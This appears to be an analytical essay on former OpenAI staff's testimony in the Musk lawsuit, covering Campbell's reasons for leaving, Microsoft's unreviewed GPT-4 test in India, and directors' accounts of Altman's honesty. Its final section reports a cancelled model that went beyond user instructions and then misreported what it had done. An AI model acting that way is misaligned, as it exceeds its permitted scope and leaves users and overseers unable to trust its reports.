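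| "Some of the shifts over the last ~year" had unsettled her | OpenAI turned from research to products, and its new directors had less safety experience | Much more specific |
| The mission "is not simply to 'build AGI'" | Computing power for commercial products was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" | Same distinction |
| OpenAI's approach to safety "might not be sufficient" for far more powerful AI | The company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" | Similar worry, now with an example |
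| People should "say true things even if they are inconvenient" | Nothing similar reported | Absent |
| AGI is "not just another tech product" | OpenAI had become product-focused | The advice is now a criticism |
| Working there was "a true privilege" | OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's | Much cooler |

Her reason for leaving hardly changed in eighteen months, which makes it more credible. She eventually explained the "shifts", but only the change of directors falls clearly within the year before she left. According to both her testimony and Adler's recollections, the turn towards products took longer.

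Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reported that Campbell "quit over safety" and believed OpenAI was abandoning its commitment to it. Her quoted words don't go that far. She said it would be difficult to achieve the mission "without that kind of work being done", meaning the work of the teams OpenAI had closed. But she left because she could no longer do that work there, which could also happen at a company committed to safety.

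Under cross-examination, she accepted that OpenAI probably needed significant funding to build AGI. She also agreed that commercial AI products required a lot of computing power, but denied that the mission necessarily required it. Her answers are consistent only if building AGI and achieving the mission are separate things, as she had told her colleagues in 2024.

Altman testified the following week that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). If he is right, OpenAI could not have stayed among the leading developers without the commercial turn that Campbell regretted. Altman and Campbell disagree about whether OpenAI had to be one of those developers to do its job. A laboratory could, in principle, try to make AGI go well through research and policy while others built it, but it would have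 much less say over how they built it.

OpenAI's lawyers also got her to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. This was awkward for Musk, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was as careful as it had promised to be.

Campbell had signed the November 2023 staff letter calling for Altman's return. She told the jury she did so because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Ilya Sutskever testified that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The number of signatures was therefore a poor measure of how much the staff trusted Altman.

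### Errors in the coverage, and the verdict

Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 in a job outside policy research and moved to policy research later, although TechCrunch reported that she joined the AGI Readiness team in 2021.

The Piedmont Exedra made a more misleading mistake when it reported that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close both her team and Superalignment. Superalignment had ended in May, days after *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported its leaders' exits. The wrong date makes two decisions about five months apart look like a single purge. Business Insider's claim that both teams already existed when Campbell arrived can't be right either, because OpenAI didn't announce Superalignment until July 2023.

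The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict is weak evidence either way about OpenAI's safety record, because the lawsuit was about what the company owed Musk and its charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyer said in closing arguments that Musk had placed no restrictions on his donations and that nobody had promised to keep the business a non-profit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, and a juror could have accepted both claims while also believing everything Campbell said.

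### The GPT-4 test in India

Campbell's one concrete example was the incident Kokotajlo had described in 2024, when Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India. The incident concerned Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft has written that the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. The review was supposed to happen before a model's first release and before a partner built it into a product.

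In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the still unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

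Parts of this were already public. Fortune (2023) had reported that users in India seemed to have met Bing's erratic chatbot, which called itself Sydney, months before it became notorious elsewhere. Semafor had criticised Microsoft for initially not disclosing that it had tested the chatbot there. Kokotajlo added that the test lacked a safety review.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, initially denied the charge, saying the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Roose (2024) reported in an updated version of the story that Microsoft had looked again after publication and withdrawn its denial. Shaw now said that Bing had run "a small flight", or limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later.

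Many readers never saw the correction. The copy of the story in the NZ Herald still has the denial, and Casey Newton relied on it in Platformer when he complained that the whistleblowers' charges felt thin. The one specific complaint he found in the story turned out to be largely true.

Microsoft confirmed the GPT-4 test in India almost two years before April 2026, the date given in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which places the confirmation after a New Yorker investigation. According to Madhyamam, the New Yorker's reporters added that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI at the time, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

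Campbell testified that the model did not present a huge risk. She thought the breach mattered because OpenAI needed safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably" before the technology became more powerful. This is the better argument, because a harmless outcome in India is weak evidence that skipping a review is safe, and staff who get used to skipping reviews of weak models may also skip the review of a dangerous one.

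The episode also makes Kokotajlo a more believable witness. He was right about both the model and the missing approval, though he was repeating what he had heard and a large company flatly contradicted him. This should make his account of telling Altman to "pivot to safety" somewhat more credible, although it still has no second source.

The episode is weaker evidence about OpenAI's own conduct. Microsoft ran the trial, and if OpenAI advised against it, OpenAI's failure was mainly that it did not restrain a powerful partner. One case also does not establish Kokotajlo's broader claim that the safety board rarely slowed anything down. The board may have given its later approval without much scrutiny, or it may have examined the trial and found nothing wrong.

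Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI describes an episode from winter 2022. Altman told the company's directors that the safety board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The episode reflects badly on Altman, but it also suggests that the safety board did not simply approve whatever it received.

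### Evidence about Altman's honesty

The trial produced much more evidence about distrust of the company or its leaders, the reason Kokotajlo and Ngo shared. Toner testified that the directors dismissed Altman over "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, and that there was "no one single cause". McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

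McCauley also testified that Altman wrongly claimed OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety board review. Business Insider dates this claim to before a launch in India, but OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in late 2023, about a year after the Bing test, so the article probably combines two separate incidents.

Altman rejected these descriptions and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The three directors had lost a bitter fight with him, and Sutskever later said he regretted his part in it. But Sutskever wrote his memo before Musk sued, so the lawsuit can't have influenced it.

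Todor Markov, another of the twelve former employees, had made a similar accusation in a declaration filed with the 2025 brief. He wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements, and that OpenAI had used its charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff. Markov worked for Anthropic by then, which is one reason a sceptic might doubt him. But he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

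By the time Ngo wrote that he found it harder to trust that his work would do good, people who had observed Altman much more closely had already reached harsher conclusions. Their evidence makes Ngo's distrust look reasonable, but it doesn't show that Kokotajlo's forecast is right. A chief executive who misleads his board about product reviews might still take more care when the stakes are higher, although few people would want to rely on that.

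### Hindsight and the lawyers' questions

Campbell testified about eighteen months after leaving OpenAI. By then she had seen the fight over non-profit control, and she may have remembered a messy few years as a steadier decline than she noticed at the time. Where her testimony and her 2024 message differ, the message is better evidence of why she resigned.

Musk's lawyers also chose her as a witness and decided what to ask, and they had no reason to ask what she had enjoyed about OpenAI. Reporters then picked the most striking answers from several hours of testimony. The lack of warmth in the reported answers therefore doesn't mean she had changed her mind.

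Some features of a trial also make testimony more reliable. Campbell was under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge anything she exaggerated. She volunteered that the India model was not very dangerous and conceded points that hurt Musk's case, which a witness trying to help him would have avoided. Her evidence is more useful than that of David Schizer, Musk's expert on non-profit governance. He charged $1,500 an hour and gave opinions on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume, so he could add nothing about what happened inside OpenAI.

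Her testimony also bears on why the 2024 statements contained so few specific incidents. Reporters heard Campbell describe a gradual change in the company's character and one breach that was already known. If her polite message had left out an alarming event, testifying gave her an obvious chance to reveal it. It is therefore more likely that she left after many small disappointments, although confidentiality may still have limited what she could tell the court.

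### What Brundage and Kokotajlo did next

Brundage took no part in the lawsuit but criticised OpenAI elsewhere. In March 2025 he objected to how the company described its release of GPT-2, a language model it had released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. OpenAI had since called this approach more cautious than the model warranted. Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that the caution had been sensible given what people knew then, and he worried that the company was now asking for too much proof of danger before it would slow down.

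Brundage has largely achieved what he left to do, by the standards he set in his essay. He wanted to work on issues that "cut across the whole AI industry", and the audits AVERI promotes concern every leading developer. He has also publicly contradicted OpenAI, which would have been very hard to do as an adviser to its board.

His independence is less complete. Refusing cash reduces the conflict of interest, but AVERI still takes credits from those developers. Credits are worth money to an organisation that studies AI, and a company could withdraw them from one it disliked.

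It is much harder to say whether Brundage has had more influence than he would have had by staying. OpenAI's decision to host outside assessors on site is close to what an advocate of audits would want. But the company may have done this for reasons other than his advocacy, and nobody can observe what he would have persuaded it to do from inside.

Kokotajlo now works at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit best known for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of how advanced AI could go badly wrong. In 2026, he and five co-authors called for a deal between the major powers to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Under their plan, AI companies would be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so outsiders could check their work.

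His proposed remedy has changed more than his worry has. In April 2024 he had lost confidence in one company, and a better-run OpenAI might have satisfied him. By 2026 he wanted rules for companies in several countries, which is much closer to Adler's view that even a responsible developer can't safely slow down alone. By then he had spent two more years thinking about the problem and OpenAI had many more serious rivals, so the change doesn't mean that the race was his real reason for leaving.

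### The end of Mission Alignment

Platformer reported that some of the projects Brundage left behind went to Joshua Achiam's Mission Alignment team, which Altman had announced in September 2024 to promote the company's mission. When OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026, it attributed the change to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.

That may well be true, since OpenAI reorganises often. But it had now closed two teams working on its broader mission in less than eighteen months, and each time it said the people would continue elsewhere in the company. The closures support Campbell's judgement that her kind of research had no secure place there, but they don't show that the research stopped, because Achiam's former colleagues may have taken their projects with them. OpenAI was also still recruiting senior people to work on severe risks, and hired a new head of preparedness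 from Anthropic in February 2026.

Achiam did not present the closure as a betrayal. In May, while he was still OpenAI's chief futurist, he was one of several witnesses who disputed Musk's claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments, according to Miller (2026). He testified that Musk had once called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's commitment to safety. As an employee, Achiam had an obvious reason to be loyal, but he knew the team's work better than almost anyone, and his testimony should count against the idea that everyone in such jobs shared Campbell's view.

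### A cancelled model and another resignation

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned release of a new model after tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). This is OpenAI's best answer so far to Kokotajlo's original complaint that its safety procedures rarely slowed anything down, because here they seem to have stopped a release completely.

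The decision was easier than it might appear because it served both the company's commercial interest and public safety. Few customers want an assistant that ignores its instructions and misreports its actions. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but the company's own testers thought was dangerous.

Within about a week David Robinson, a senior safety employee, resigned and published an essay arguing that the AI industry was moving too quickly and not taking safety seriously. Ghosh (2026), in *ChatGPT's Safety Leader Quits, Says 'Company Culture Is Broken'*, reported that Robinson also criticised OpenAI's approach. His complaint about speed resembles Kokotajlo's and Adler's, but OpenAI's models were far more powerful by the time he resigned. Either the cancelled release did not reassure him, or he had already decided to resign before the cancellation.
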